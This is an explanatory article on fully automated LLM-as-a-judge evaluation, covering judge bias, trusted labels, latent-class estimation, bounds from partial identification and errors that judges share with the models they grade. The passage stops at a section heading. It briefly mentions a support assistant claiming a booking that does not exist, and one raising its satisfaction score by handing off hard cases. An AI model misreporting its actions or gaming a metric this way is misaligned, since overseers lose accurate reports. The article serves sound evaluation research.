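# Ground truth and shared bias in fully automated LLM evaluation

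## What does an automated evaluation pipeline measure, and what counts as ground truth?

Automated evaluation tests an AI system without a person checking each answer. When the system is a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, the grader is now often another LLM. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". The *target system* is the model or product under test. The *judge* is the LLM that grades its outputs, and a *verdict* is the judge's grade for one output, usually pass or fail.

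Teams automate evaluation because human raters are slow and expensive. Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* that human rating of Salesforce's voice-agent conversations costs roughly a hundred times as much as using an automated judge that listens to the audio. If a rater needs seven minutes to score one call, scoring a hundred calls with three raters each takes 35 hours of work. At that rate, 10,000 calls a week would take 3,500 hours, the full working time of almost ninety people. Rating written answers is faster, but still slow and expensive enough that teams have reason to automate it.

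Few teams have removed people from evaluation entirely. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 74% of surveyed teams relied on human checks and 52% on an LLM judge. In its case studies, every team that used a judge also had people review some outputs. Yet according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most pipelines either treat the judge's outputs as the truth or apply only rough corrections. These findings are compatible because a team can have experts read a few dozen conversations a week and still report the judge's pass rate unadjusted.

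### From test input to decision

An imaginary online shop has a support assistant that gives 10,000 answers a week. The shop's evaluation pipeline starts with test inputs, which here are the week's real customer questions. Before a release, they might instead be stored questions or conversations in which another model plays the customer. The choice of inputs limits what the score can measure, since a test set with no refund questions gives no information about refunds.

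The target system, which is the model together with its instructions, tools and data, then answers and may also take actions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, the full record of what happened, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. For example, an assistant can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. A judge that reads only the transcript grades that claim without checking whether the reservation exists.

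Next the judge receives a prompt with the question, the answer and a rubric, which sets out the criteria an answer must meet. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common formats, in which the judge scores a single answer, picks the better of two, or compares an answer with a reference. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, uses a strict version of the reference format. Its judge receives an expert's answer, the model's answer and one criterion at a time, and may reply only "true" or "false".

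A line in the shop's rubric might read "the answer gives the correct refund deadline". The line does not state the deadline, so the verdict depends on the information the judge has. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes systems from Meta where this difficulty is acute, because agents answer for many merchants and the same sentence about delivery can be true for one and false for another. Luo and Gao therefore treat the facts available to the judge as part of the verdict and keep them in a single versioned store.

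The judge's reply is text, and a small program, the parser, has to turn it into a grade. This sounds like plumbing, but it can move the score. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of research integrity with 21,600 responses, one judge returned a readable verdict 99.50% of the time and another 95.47%. Pipelines handle the unreadable remainder differently:

- L2-Bench retries once with an error message.
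- *SaaSBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, leaves the item out of both the points earned and the points available.
- *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, retries and then reports an evaluation failure.
- In a debate experiment by Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, an unreadable first-round reply silently became a vote for answer A.

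Suppose 4.5% of the shop's verdicts were unreadable and 85% of the rest were passes. The score is 85% if the unreadable verdicts are left out and 81% if they are counted as failures, even though the answers are the same.

The grades are then aggregated. The simplest aggregate is the pass rate, which is the number of passes divided by the number of graded answers, but many pipelines combine several criteria first. Luo and Gao use explicit logical rules to combine more than a dozen narrow verdicts into one result per conversation, and they note that editing a rule can change the reported figure even when the conversations stay the same.

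In the last step, someone uses the score to make a decision. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users, releases a new version of a support agent to customers only if it does at least as well as the current one in judge-scored tests. The new version first goes into an A/B test, which splits live traffic between versions.

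The pipeline measures the share of outputs that one particular judge accepts, with one prompt and one parser, on one set of inputs. The team wants to know a different quantity, the share of outputs that are good.

### Ground truth and trusted labels

*Ground truth* is whether an output meets the standard the evaluation is meant to measure. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) formally distinguishes it from the judge's verdict. Each output has a true label Z, which is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if not, and a verdict Ẑ on the same scale. The evaluation aims to measure θ, the probability that Z = 1, but the pass rate it reports estimates the probability that Ẑ = 1. The two probabilities are equal for every value of θ only if the judge is perfect.

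Nobody can observe Z directly, so a team has to use a *trusted label*, a grade from a source outside the pipeline that the team treats as ground truth. Four kinds of trusted label are common.

- An expert grade. A specialist can apply a subtle standard, such as whether an answer follows company policy in an odd case. Experts are scarce, and their hours cost the most.
- A rater majority. Several people grade the same output and the most common grade wins, so one careless rater does little damage. SciIntBench built its reference labels this way, with three annotators on 997 responses. The weakness is that pooling assumes a single right grade for each item, as *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) points out, and a two-to-one split then looks the same as unanimity.
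- An executable check. A program runs the code, or compares the deadline in an answer with the policy database. Such checks are fast and repeatable, but brittle. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After repairs to the grading and the tasks, and with a less restrictive setup for the model, the score was 95%.
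- A real outcome. The customer was satisfied, or solved the problem without calling again. Nothing is closer to what the business cares about, and Gupta and colleagues found that their offline scores correlated strongly with such outcomes. But outcomes arrive late and teams can game them. An assistant's satisfaction score goes up if it hands the hard cases to human staff.

Outcomes pose another problem for the shop because a customer who hears the wrong refund deadline may well leave a top rating two minutes later. Human labels contain mistakes too. All of these labels are useful because they come from a source other than the models in the pipeline.

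A *closed pipeline* is one in which models do every step and no trusted label enters. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises against relying on one and tells evaluators in its guide to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. In continuous production, teams can keep trusted labels in two forms. An *anchor set* is a fixed set of outputs with frozen trusted labels, which the current judge grades repeatedly. A *rolling sample* is a new random sample of recent outputs that teams send to human raters at regular intervals. Teams use both to detect *judge drift*, a loss of agreement between the judge and trusted labels over time, whether the judge or the inputs changed.

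### Setting verdicts against trusted labels

Suppose the shop had a trusted label for each of the week's 10,000 answers. The comparison would fill a two-by-two table.

| | Answer is right | Answer is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes it | 7,600 | 900 | 8,500 |
| Judge fails it | 100 | 1,400 | 1,500 |
| Total | 7,700 | 2,300 | 10,000 |

The 900 wrong answers that passed all give an outdated refund deadline, which the judge also uses. The 100 right answers that failed give the current deadline. The remaining 1,400 wrong answers contain other mistakes, which the judge caught.

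The dashboard shows 85%. The truth is 77%. Later comparisons need names for several quantities in the table:

- *Judge bias* is the average verdict minus the average trusted label for a given target system: 85% − 77%, or 8 percentage points too high.
- The *agreement rate* is the share of outputs on which verdict and trusted label coincide: (7,600 + 1,400) / 10,000 = 90%.
- *Sensitivity* is the share of good outputs that the judge passes: 7,600 / 7,700 = 0.987.
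- *Specificity* is the share of bad outputs that the judge fails: 1,400 / 2,300 = 0.609.

An agreement rate of 90% is typical of published judges, but a judge can reach it while passing many bad answers. The two judges in SciIntBench matched the human majority on 90.8% and 91.5% of responses. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory in AI agents, reports 92.67% on 300 items. The judge in the shop also has 90% agreement, yet it passes nearly four in ten bad answers. Its agreement rate is high because most answers are good and it is right about almost all of those. A judge that passed everything without reading it would still agree with the truth 77% of the time.

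Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance given how often each side assigns "pass", and divides by the largest value that difference could have. The shop's judge gets (0.90 − 0.689) / (1 − 0.689) = 0.68, and the judge that passes everything gets zero. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found cases where judges agreed with one another on a high percentage of items while the chance-corrected figure was near zero or negative.

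Kappa still combines two kinds of mistake into one number, and it shifts with the mix of good and bad answers. Luo and Gao prefer sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which they call the net detection rate. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for verdicts that carry no information. The shop's judge has a rate of 0.596, so if both error rates hold steady, a true improvement of ten points will appear on the dashboard as about six. At Meta, a group of judges had been in production for over a year when auditors first measured its net detection rate. For failures of the agent's own ability, as opposed to gaps in the merchant's data, the rate was −0.022, although the metrics for the individual components had all looked acceptable.

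### Random error and systematic error

Some of a judge's mistakes change from one run to the next. Grading each answer several times reduces this random error. If a judge flipped 5% of its verdicts by chance, taking the majority of five gradings would leave about 0.1% flipped.

Systematic errors recur on every run. Yang and colleagues sampled the same judge repeatedly on answer pairs built to mislead graders, and measured how far its errors coincided on a scale from 0 (independent errors) to 1 (identical errors). The figure was between 0.94 and 0.97 for judges from the Qwen3 family and between 0.66 and 0.71 for the MiniMax family, so these judges repeated most of their errors. A consistent judge is therefore not necessarily accurate, and Sayyad and colleagues describe their own judge's consistency only as stability.

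More data does not help either. Lee and colleagues show that the expected pass rate is

(sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity).

For the shop this is 0.596 × 0.77 + 0.391 = 0.85. The formula does not include the number of answers, so grading more of them would not remove the error. With 10,000 answers, the 95% margin for sampling error is about 0.7 points on either side of 85%. With a million, the margin would shrink to 0.07 points, but the interval would still be centered on 85% instead of the true 77%. With this judge, the dashboard will overstate the rate of any product whose true rate is below about 97%.

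One source of systematic error is *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to grade outputs from itself or related models higher than their quality warrants. Another is a quirk of a single model, such as a preference for long answers. A *panel* combines the verdicts of several judges, usually by majority vote, and may outvote such a quirk. The refund deadline is a case of *shared error*, a mistake that the target system makes and the judge accepts because it makes the same mistake. *Bias replication* occurs when shared errors enter the evaluation results as correct outputs. In the shop's week this happened 900 times, so more than one in ten of the passes on the dashboard are answers that gave a customer the wrong date, and the verdicts don't show which ones.

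## Why can a pipeline that grades itself not detect errors it shares with its judge?

The shop could get the same 8,500 passes and 1,500 failures at different levels of true quality. Suppose 900 of the passing answers give the return period as 30 days, and 100 of the failing answers give it as 14 days. If the shop's policy is 30 days, every verdict is correct and quality is 85%. But if the shop cut the period to 14 days last month, and the assistant and the judge both still use the old figure, the 900 passing answers are wrong, the 100 failing answers are right, and quality is 77%.

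| | Policy is 30 days | Policy is 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge passes | 8,500 | 8,500 |
| Wrong answers among the passes | 0 | 900 |
| Right answers among the failures | 0 | 100 |
| Pass rate on the dashboard | 85% | 85% |
| True quality | 85% | 77% |

The two worlds differ only in the policy document, which the pipeline does not read, so the week's logs are identical in both. They contain the same questions, answers, verdicts and reasons for each verdict. Any program, however elaborate, will therefore compute the same numbers from the logs in both worlds. A customer who trusted the 30 days will eventually complain about a refused refund, but that complaint is a trusted label.

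### Verdicts alone are compatible with any level of quality

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove a general version of this in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*. They study the case where researchers use LLMs to label text, for instance as toxic or harmless, and nobody observes the true labels. The same mathematics applies to a judge that grades answers.

Let θ be the share of good outputs. For each output the team stores some record u, which may be one verdict, a list of verdicts from several named judges, or a whole grid of judges and repeated prompts. Write p(u) for the frequency of record u among all outputs, q₁(u) for its frequency among good outputs and q₀(u) for its frequency among bad ones. Then

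p(u) = (1 − θ) q₀(u) + θ q₁(u).

The team observes only the left-hand side. When u is a single verdict, q₁(pass) is the judge's sensitivity and q₀(pass) is 1 minus its specificity. The first world gives 0.15 × 0 + 0.85 × 1 = 0.85, and the second gives 0.23 × 0.391 + 0.77 × 0.987 = 0.85.

Unless some assumption rules out q₀ = q₁, every value of θ from 0 to 1 fits the data (Proposition 1 of the paper). If q₀ and q₁ both equal p, the right-hand side becomes (1 − θ) p(u) + θ p(u), which equals p(u) for any θ. This describes a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. If such a judge passed 85% of answers at random, a product that is always right and a product that is always wrong would both show a pass rate of 85%. Adding judges or repeating prompts makes the record u longer, but the proof holds for a record of any length.

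Assuming that a real judge does better than a lottery does little to narrow the range for θ unless we also assume how much better, and we can't learn that from the verdicts. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer examine three standard versions of this assumption. The first requires good outputs to receive at least as many passes on average as bad ones. The second, first-order stochastic dominance, requires good outputs to reach any given number of passes at least as often as bad ones. The strictest, the monotone likelihood ratio, requires that more passes never make an output less likely to be good. All three allow equality, so the lottery satisfies them and θ can still be anywhere from 0 to 1. Requiring a strict advantage hardly helps, because a judge that beats the lottery by one case in a billion would meet the requirement.

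Error bars have the same problem. Suppose a procedure turns a sample of verdicts into an interval for θ, and the interval must contain the true value at least 95% of the time in every admissible world, including lottery worlds. For any value t, there is a lottery world in which true quality is t and the verdicts have exactly the distribution that the team observes, so the interval must contain t at least 95% of the time. This holds for both t = 0 and t = 1, so the interval must cover the whole range from 0 to 100% at least 90% of the time, regardless of sample size.

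The result assumes that each output is either good or bad and that the analyst sees only the judges' reports. It does not show that judges are poor, and in the first world the dashboard is exactly right. It also does not make a quality of 5% plausible. Staff who have seen the judge catch real mistakes know that its verdicts are not random, but they learned this by checking answers themselves. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer apply a known fact about mixtures to LLM panels and present it as a useful discipline on applied work.

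### What independent judges would add

A long-established method estimates error rates without any true answers. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* for patient records, where several observers may record the same fact differently and nobody knows the right entry. The algorithm starts with a guess at the true entries, such as the entry most observers recorded for each fact. It estimates each observer's error rates against that guess, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates barely change.

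The method relies on *conditional independence*. Among outputs that are truly good, one judge's verdict must not help predict another's, and the same must hold among outputs that are truly bad. Two judges can then agree more often than chance only because both respond to the true quality, so their agreement measures their accuracy.

The method needs three judges because two give too few numbers to solve for the unknowns. Three pass/fail judges can produce eight patterns of verdicts, and since the eight frequencies add up to 1, seven of them are free. If the judges err independently, there are also seven unknowns: three sensitivities, three specificities and θ. Two judges give only three free numbers for five unknowns. If the judges don't err independently, good and bad outputs can each have their own seven free pattern frequencies. With θ, that makes fifteen unknowns, but three judges still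 give only seven numbers.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, write out the solution. Let J₁, J₂ and J₃ be the judges' net detection rates (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), and let v stand for θ(1 − θ). Under independence, the covariance between the verdicts of judges 1 and 2 is c₁₂ = v J₁ J₂, and the other two pairs follow the same pattern. The three-way moment T is the average product of the three verdicts' deviations from their means, and it equals v(1 − 2θ) J₁ J₂ J₃. A team can compute all four quantities from its logs and then solve for the rest:

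1. Divide T² by the product of the three covariances. The J terms cancel, and the result r equals (1 − 4v)/v, so v = 1/(r + 4).
2. Solve θ(1 − θ) = v. This has two solutions, mirrored around one half. A negative T selects the higher one.
3. Recover each judge's net detection rate, for example from J₁² = c₁₂c₁₃/(v c₂₃).

Suppose the shop had three independent judges, each with a net detection rate of 0.6, in a week when true quality was 77%. The covariances would be 0.0638 and T would be −0.0207. That gives r = 1.65 and v = 0.177, so θ is either 0.77 or 0.23. Because T is negative, θ must be 0.77, and the shop can work this out without labeling any answers.

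Even so, the method needs outside evidence that all three judges do better than chance, because three judges that were all worse than chance by the same amount would produce the same logs if the true quality were 23%.

### What happens when the judges share errors

If the shop has three judges that all use the old refund deadline and return the same verdict on every answer, each pair of verdicts has a covariance of 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. The same three steps then give v = 0.1275, θ = 0.85 and a net detection rate of 1 for every judge. The method therefore rates all three judges as perfect, although each passed 900 wrong answers that week. This happens because it attributes all agreement between judges to whether the answers are correct, when some of it came from a shared mistake.

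Weaker dependence among judges causes smaller errors in the estimate. Ameur and colleagues simulated three judges whose mistakes had a common component, and the formula that assumes independence returned 0.502 when the true value was 0.525. When they let the moments deviate from their values under independence by half as much as in the simulation, the estimate ranged from 0.457 to 0.547. Allowing the full deviation widened the range to 0.413 to 0.597. The three sets of verdicts do not determine how much deviation to allow, so that information has to come from elsewhere, such as human labels. The 2.3-point error is modest and the setting is artificial, but a team with only the verdicts could not tell whether its own error was two points or eight.

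Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested the assumption on real verdicts. Seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) each graded the same responses ten times. Combining the seven models with three prompts and two sets of human-labeled responses gave 42 settings. They then fitted a statistical model that treats the ten verdicts on a response as independent given the truth. Its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate, the share of bad responses that a judge passes, did not contain the rate calculated from human labels in any of the 42 settings. It also underestimated the total error rate (false acceptances plus false rejections) in every setting, by a median of 0.31.

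This happens for the same reason as with the shop's three identical judges. Correlated verdicts cluster at zero or ten passes out of ten, and the statistical model fits this pattern by pushing both error rates toward zero. Ten runs of one LLM are about the least independent judges a team could choose, so a panel of different LLMs should do better. Zhang and Martinez also tried a statistical model with an extra parameter for correlation. On the easier set, its intervals contained the actual false acceptance rate about 90% of the time, but they were roughly twelve times as wide. That model still assumes that the judge does better than chance, and in the seven settings where this was false, it ranked bad responses above good ones.

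With three judges, a test for independence may not reveal a false assumption, because the model has as many unknowns as the data have numbers and can fit well anyway. More judges leave some room for a test, as *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, a study of genetic tests, points out. It adds that positively correlated errors would make all the genetic tests look more accurate than they are.

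Medical statisticians have found that such checks have little power. According to a summary by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Albert and Dodd showed in 2004 that the estimates depend on the assumed form of dependence, and that one form can rarely be distinguished from another using the data. Follow-up work found that the choice of form was unimportant when the truth was known for even a small percentage of cases. LLM researchers who test for independence also use labels. For example, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compares a panel's real majority vote with simulated votes drawn independently from each judge's error rates, given the true label.

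The simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming tests were independent produced bias, but was still much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. This advantage shrinks as the judges become more alike. With three identical judges it is gone, and the formula returns the pass rate. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), which derives closed-form estimates for three tests, concludes that these estimates "clearly have no basis" when independence fails.

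### What a closed pipeline can detect

Some faults show up in the logs, most clearly as disagreement between judges. If a second judge gave a different verdict on 600 of the shop's 10,000 answers, one of the two would be wrong each time. Together they would have made at least 600 mistakes, so at least one judge would have made 300 or more.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, builds alarms on this logic. The user sets a minimum accuracy, and a program checks every tally of right and wrong verdicts compatible with the observed counts. The alarm goes off if no tally lets all the judges meet the minimum. Corrada-Emmanuel's *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) stresses that such alarms produce no false positives. In one example, two graders compared 25 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot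 replies, and chose the first answer, the second or a tie. Their totals alone proved that at least one grader was below about 46% accuracy on at least one of the three options. One of the graders, OpenAI's GPT-4, was right on only about 14% of the ties, so the alarm was correct but greatly understated the problem. When judges agree completely, the logic rules out nothing, including the possibility that all of them are wrong, so the refund deadline would never set off such an alarm.

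A pipeline can also detect order effects without labels, by checking whether its judge picks the same answer when the two being compared swap places. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran this check on 21 judges from nine providers. They presented every pair in both orders and measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the answer shown first. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B scored 0.192, yet both returned nearly the same verdicts when asked again, with test-retest reliability above 0.95. Simple repetition misses this bias because a judge that always chose the first answer would repeat its verdicts perfectly.

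A judge can pass the swap test and still often pick the wrong answer. Norman and colleagues also ran their judges on JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini both had very little position bias (0.004 and 0.013), but Claude Opus 4.6 matched the JudgeBench label 95.6% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 69.6%. A team that ran only the swap test would have seen little difference between the two judges.

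Repeating the same question is an even weaker check. The two judges in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) gave exactly the same score again 97.3% and 92.3% of the time, but their agreement with human raters was limited. Repeatedly sampling the target system also misses errors that it makes consistently. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 extra answers to each question and separated the errors that a model repeated every time from those that varied. They tested whether semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers changes between samples, could detect each kind. On their detection scale, 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the score was 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on errors that the model repeated. Among the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they compared,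 larger ones made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more.

The reliability statistics that psychologists developed for exams can also miss a judge's errors. One of these, KR-20, measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers, and it needs no labels. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, computed it on a set of short science answers whose correct grades were known by construction. KR-20 was 0.5223 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.5231 for the error-free grades, even though the judge was wrong on 4.72% of checklist items. In simulations with the error rate held at that level, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by changing how much the answers differed in quality.

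Another check is to edit the answers and see whether the verdict changes. A good judge should ignore changes of format and react to changes of substance. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found judges far better at ignoring format than at reacting to substance. Judges with high stability averaged 0.945 for stability but 0.319 for responsiveness to changes that matter. The judges tended to detect edits that broadened a claim but largely missed edits that made it more certain. This test checks more than repetition does, but someone has to decide which edits should change the verdict, and that decision is information from outside the pipeline.

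Agreement among judges has the same weakness, because judges can agree through shared blind spots as well as shared competence. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) had five LLM judges and three human raters score answers in eight Indian languages. On whether the language sounded acceptable, pairs of judges correlated at 0.356 and pairs of humans at 0.357. The judges therefore look as reliable as people if the pipeline only compares them with each other, but a judge and a human correlated at only 0.207. The gap was narrower on task quality, where raters could check whether an answer met stated constraints: judges and humans correlated at 0.418, against 0.474 between humans.

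A small legal study, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), found a starker contrast. When rating how comprehensive an analysis was, three LLM judges agreed with one another at 0.41 on a chance-corrected scale, while three human annotators agreed at only 0.09. Each judge's ratings correlated weakly with the human average (0.16 to 0.33). These results are harder to interpret because the human annotators agreed too little to provide a firm standard.

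All these checks are worth running, because a judge that fails one has a definite fault. But the shop's judge would pass every check that needs no outside information, because it applies the 30-day deadline on every run, whichever order the answers appear in, and related models apply the same deadline.

### How outside information restores a bound

Even rough knowledge of the judge's error rates can help a shop detect shared errors. For example, the shop might have good evidence that its judge passes at least 95% of good answers and fails at least 60% of bad ones.

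The judge failed 1,500 of this week's 10,000 answers and passed the other 8,500. If it fails at least 60% of bad answers, at most 1,500 / 0.60 = 2,500 answers are bad, so quality is at least 75%. If it passes at least 95% of good answers, at most 8,500 / 0.95 = 8,947 answers are good, so quality is at most 89.5%.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer state the general rule. With pass rate p, sensitivity of at least a and specificity of at least b,

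(p + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ p/a,

with the ends cut off at 0 and 1 where necessary. For pass/fail verdicts they prove that these bounds are sharp, which means that every value between them fits some judge meeting the two conditions. A narrower range needs more information. Both 77% and 85% lie inside the shop's range, so these figures do not settle whether the refund policy has changed. They do rule out 60%.

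At a high pass rate, most of the uncertainty comes from specificity. If the shop could guarantee a specificity of only 0.30, the lower bound would fall to 50%, while a guarantee of 0.90 would raise it to 83.3%. If the team knew both rates exactly, at 0.987 and 0.609, the range would narrow to a single value, 77%. In practice, a team estimates these rates from a limited number of trusted labels, which adds more uncertainty.

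The paper applies the rule to 1,000 chatbot responses, of which experts had judged 65% toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2%. Its measured sensitivity was 0.795 and specificity 0.871, which puts the true share between 49.7% and 70.7%. Replacing the measured rates with cautious lower limits widened the range to between 46.8% and 74.4%. The range also depends on how much detail about the labels the team stored. Two other models had labeled the same responses, and when the analysis used only the number of models that flagged each response, not which ones, the range without the cautious limits grew to between 34.8% and 73.1%.

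The bound holds only if the error rates apply to the outputs being graded. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of judges that grade web-browsing agents, in which one judge's sensitivity was 0.84 on the shortest third of transcripts and 0.18 on the longest third. A rate measured on short transcripts would have given a badly wrong bound for an agent that takes many steps.

### Is checking easier than producing?

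One objection is that the mathematics is correct but doesn't matter much. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, so a judge might catch the target system's mistakes even if the two are the same model. Shared errors would then be rare.

There is evidence that stronger judges catch more errors. In tests by Norman and colleagues, GPT-4o, released in 2024, picked the correct answer on 66.7% of JudgeBench items, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026, did so on 96.4%. Many of those items are math and coding problems, where a judge can work through the steps, and strong models have become good at this kind of checking. But the objection is still a claim about the judge's specificity, which Norman and colleagues could measure only because JudgeBench comes with labels.

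The advantage also shrinks when the judge has no reference answer. Zhang and Martinez withheld it in one of their prompts, so the judge had to solve the problem itself. On the harder of the two sets, all seven judges then accepted wrong responses at least as often as right ones. These models had 1 to 32 billion parameters, and several had extended reasoning switched off, so today's strongest judges would probably do better. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges without a reference also tended to give wrong answers too much credit.

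Self-checking is also weakest on the errors a team most needs it to catch, those the model repeats every time. Tan and colleagues asked models whether their own answers were true. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, detection scored 0.76 on errors that varied between samples and 0.63 on errors that the model always repeated. Using a different model as the judge may help. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B always gave the same wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6%. A team would have to measure how far this holds for other pairs of judge and target system.

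For some errors, such as the wrong refund deadline, checking an answer is no easier than producing one. The judge cannot work out the 14-day deadline by reasoning. It needs the current policy, and even that may not be enough. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with incorrect ones and asked judges to grade against them. Grading became much less reliable across a broad set of models because the judges fell back on their own knowledge, and common changes to the prompt did not fix this. The judges' knowledge was usually right in that experiment, whereas in the shop example the judge's knowledge is wrong and the policy is right. A judge that fell back on its own knowledge in the same way would still accept 30 days as the deadline, even when given the 14-day policy.

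### Do planted errors reveal the bias?

A team can also add answers it knows are wrong to the pipeline and count how many the judge passes. This gives a usable estimate of the judge's specificity, which can go directly into the bound. But each planted answer is a trusted label, because someone outside the pipeline has determined that it is wrong, so a pipeline that uses planted answers is no longer closed.

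The estimate covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Zhu planted errors in his science answers by leaving out some of the required points, often replacing them with plausible sentences on the same topic. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave credit for 10.4% of the missing points. On an earlier, easier version of the set, scores from judges in the same model family had correlated with the correct scores at 0.99 to 1.00. Much of the difference came from how hard the planted errors were to detect.

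At the shop, a tester might plant 200 answers that promise refunds for 90 days. The judge, which uses 30 days, would fail every one. The measured specificity would be 100%, which would raise the lower bound on quality to 85%, eight points above the true value. To expose the real problem, the tester would have to plant answers that say 30 days, but they would only think to do that if they already knew the policy had changed.

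## How large are the errors that judges share with the models they grade?

A judge can pass a bad answer because it shares a factual error with the target system, as the shop's judge and assistant do with the refund deadline. The two can also share a stylistic bias. If both produce long, neatly formatted answers, the judge may reward that form even where the content is weak. Self-preference is a third possible cause.

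These causes are hard to tell apart, because a model's own answers also contain its beliefs and its style. Researchers have found shared false beliefs to be common wherever they have looked for them. The evidence on self-preference is much less consistent, and the effect disappears in some careful experiments.

### Shared false beliefs

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the mistakes of more than 350 LLMs. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so overall agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes. The paper therefore measures how often two models picked the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Most of the data came from Stanford's Helm and HuggingFace's Open LLM Leaderboard, two public leaderboards that store each model's answers to multiple-choice questions.

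| | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, expected by chance | 0.333 | 0.127 |
| Same wrong answer, observed average | 0.60 | 0.423 |
| Pairs of models above chance | 97.5% | 100% |

Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. Most HuggingFace questions have ten options, so chance agreement is lower. The most striking pair was Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, which have no publicly known connection. Both were wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and on 99.87% of those they gave the same wrong answer.

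Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong options would tempt people as well as models. The figures therefore do not show that LLMs have unusual misconceptions. But a closed pipeline records a shared wrong answer as right whether the mistake comes from training data or from a tempting question.

Kim and colleagues also tested a task without fixed options. Twenty LLMs rated how well 60 resumes fit 30 job descriptions, and the team labeled 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, deviations from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65.

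Choosing a strong judge from a different company may remove only a small part of the shared errors. On HuggingFace, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's agreement on wrong answers, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, coming from the same company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. The regression implies that two average Helm models from different companies give the same answer on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong, and that this rises to about 74% when each model is one standard deviation more accurate.

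Faulty answer keys may explain some of the accuracy effect. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as sharing a mistake, and such questions make up a larger part of a strong model's apparent mistakes.

To see how shared errors affect evaluation, Kim and colleagues took the most accurate Helm model from each company and used its answers as the answer key for all the others. These judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from their own company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. A judge of this kind wrongly gives credit when both models make the same mistake, and wrongly withholds it when the other model is right and the judge is not. So

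judged accuracy − true accuracy = P(both wrong, same answer) − P(model right, judge wrong).

Suppose a judge answers 80% of questions correctly and marks a model's answer correct when it matches its own. When the judge and the model are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time. A weak model is right on 60% of questions, including 5% on which the judge is wrong, and both are wrong on 15%. The judge scores it at 60 − 5 + 9 = 64%. A strong model is right on 90%, including 12% on which the judge is wrong, and both are wrong on 8%. The judge scores it at 90 − 12 + 4.8 = 82.8%. The judge therefore measures a gap of about 19 points between the models, when the real gap is 30.

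### Similar models get higher scores

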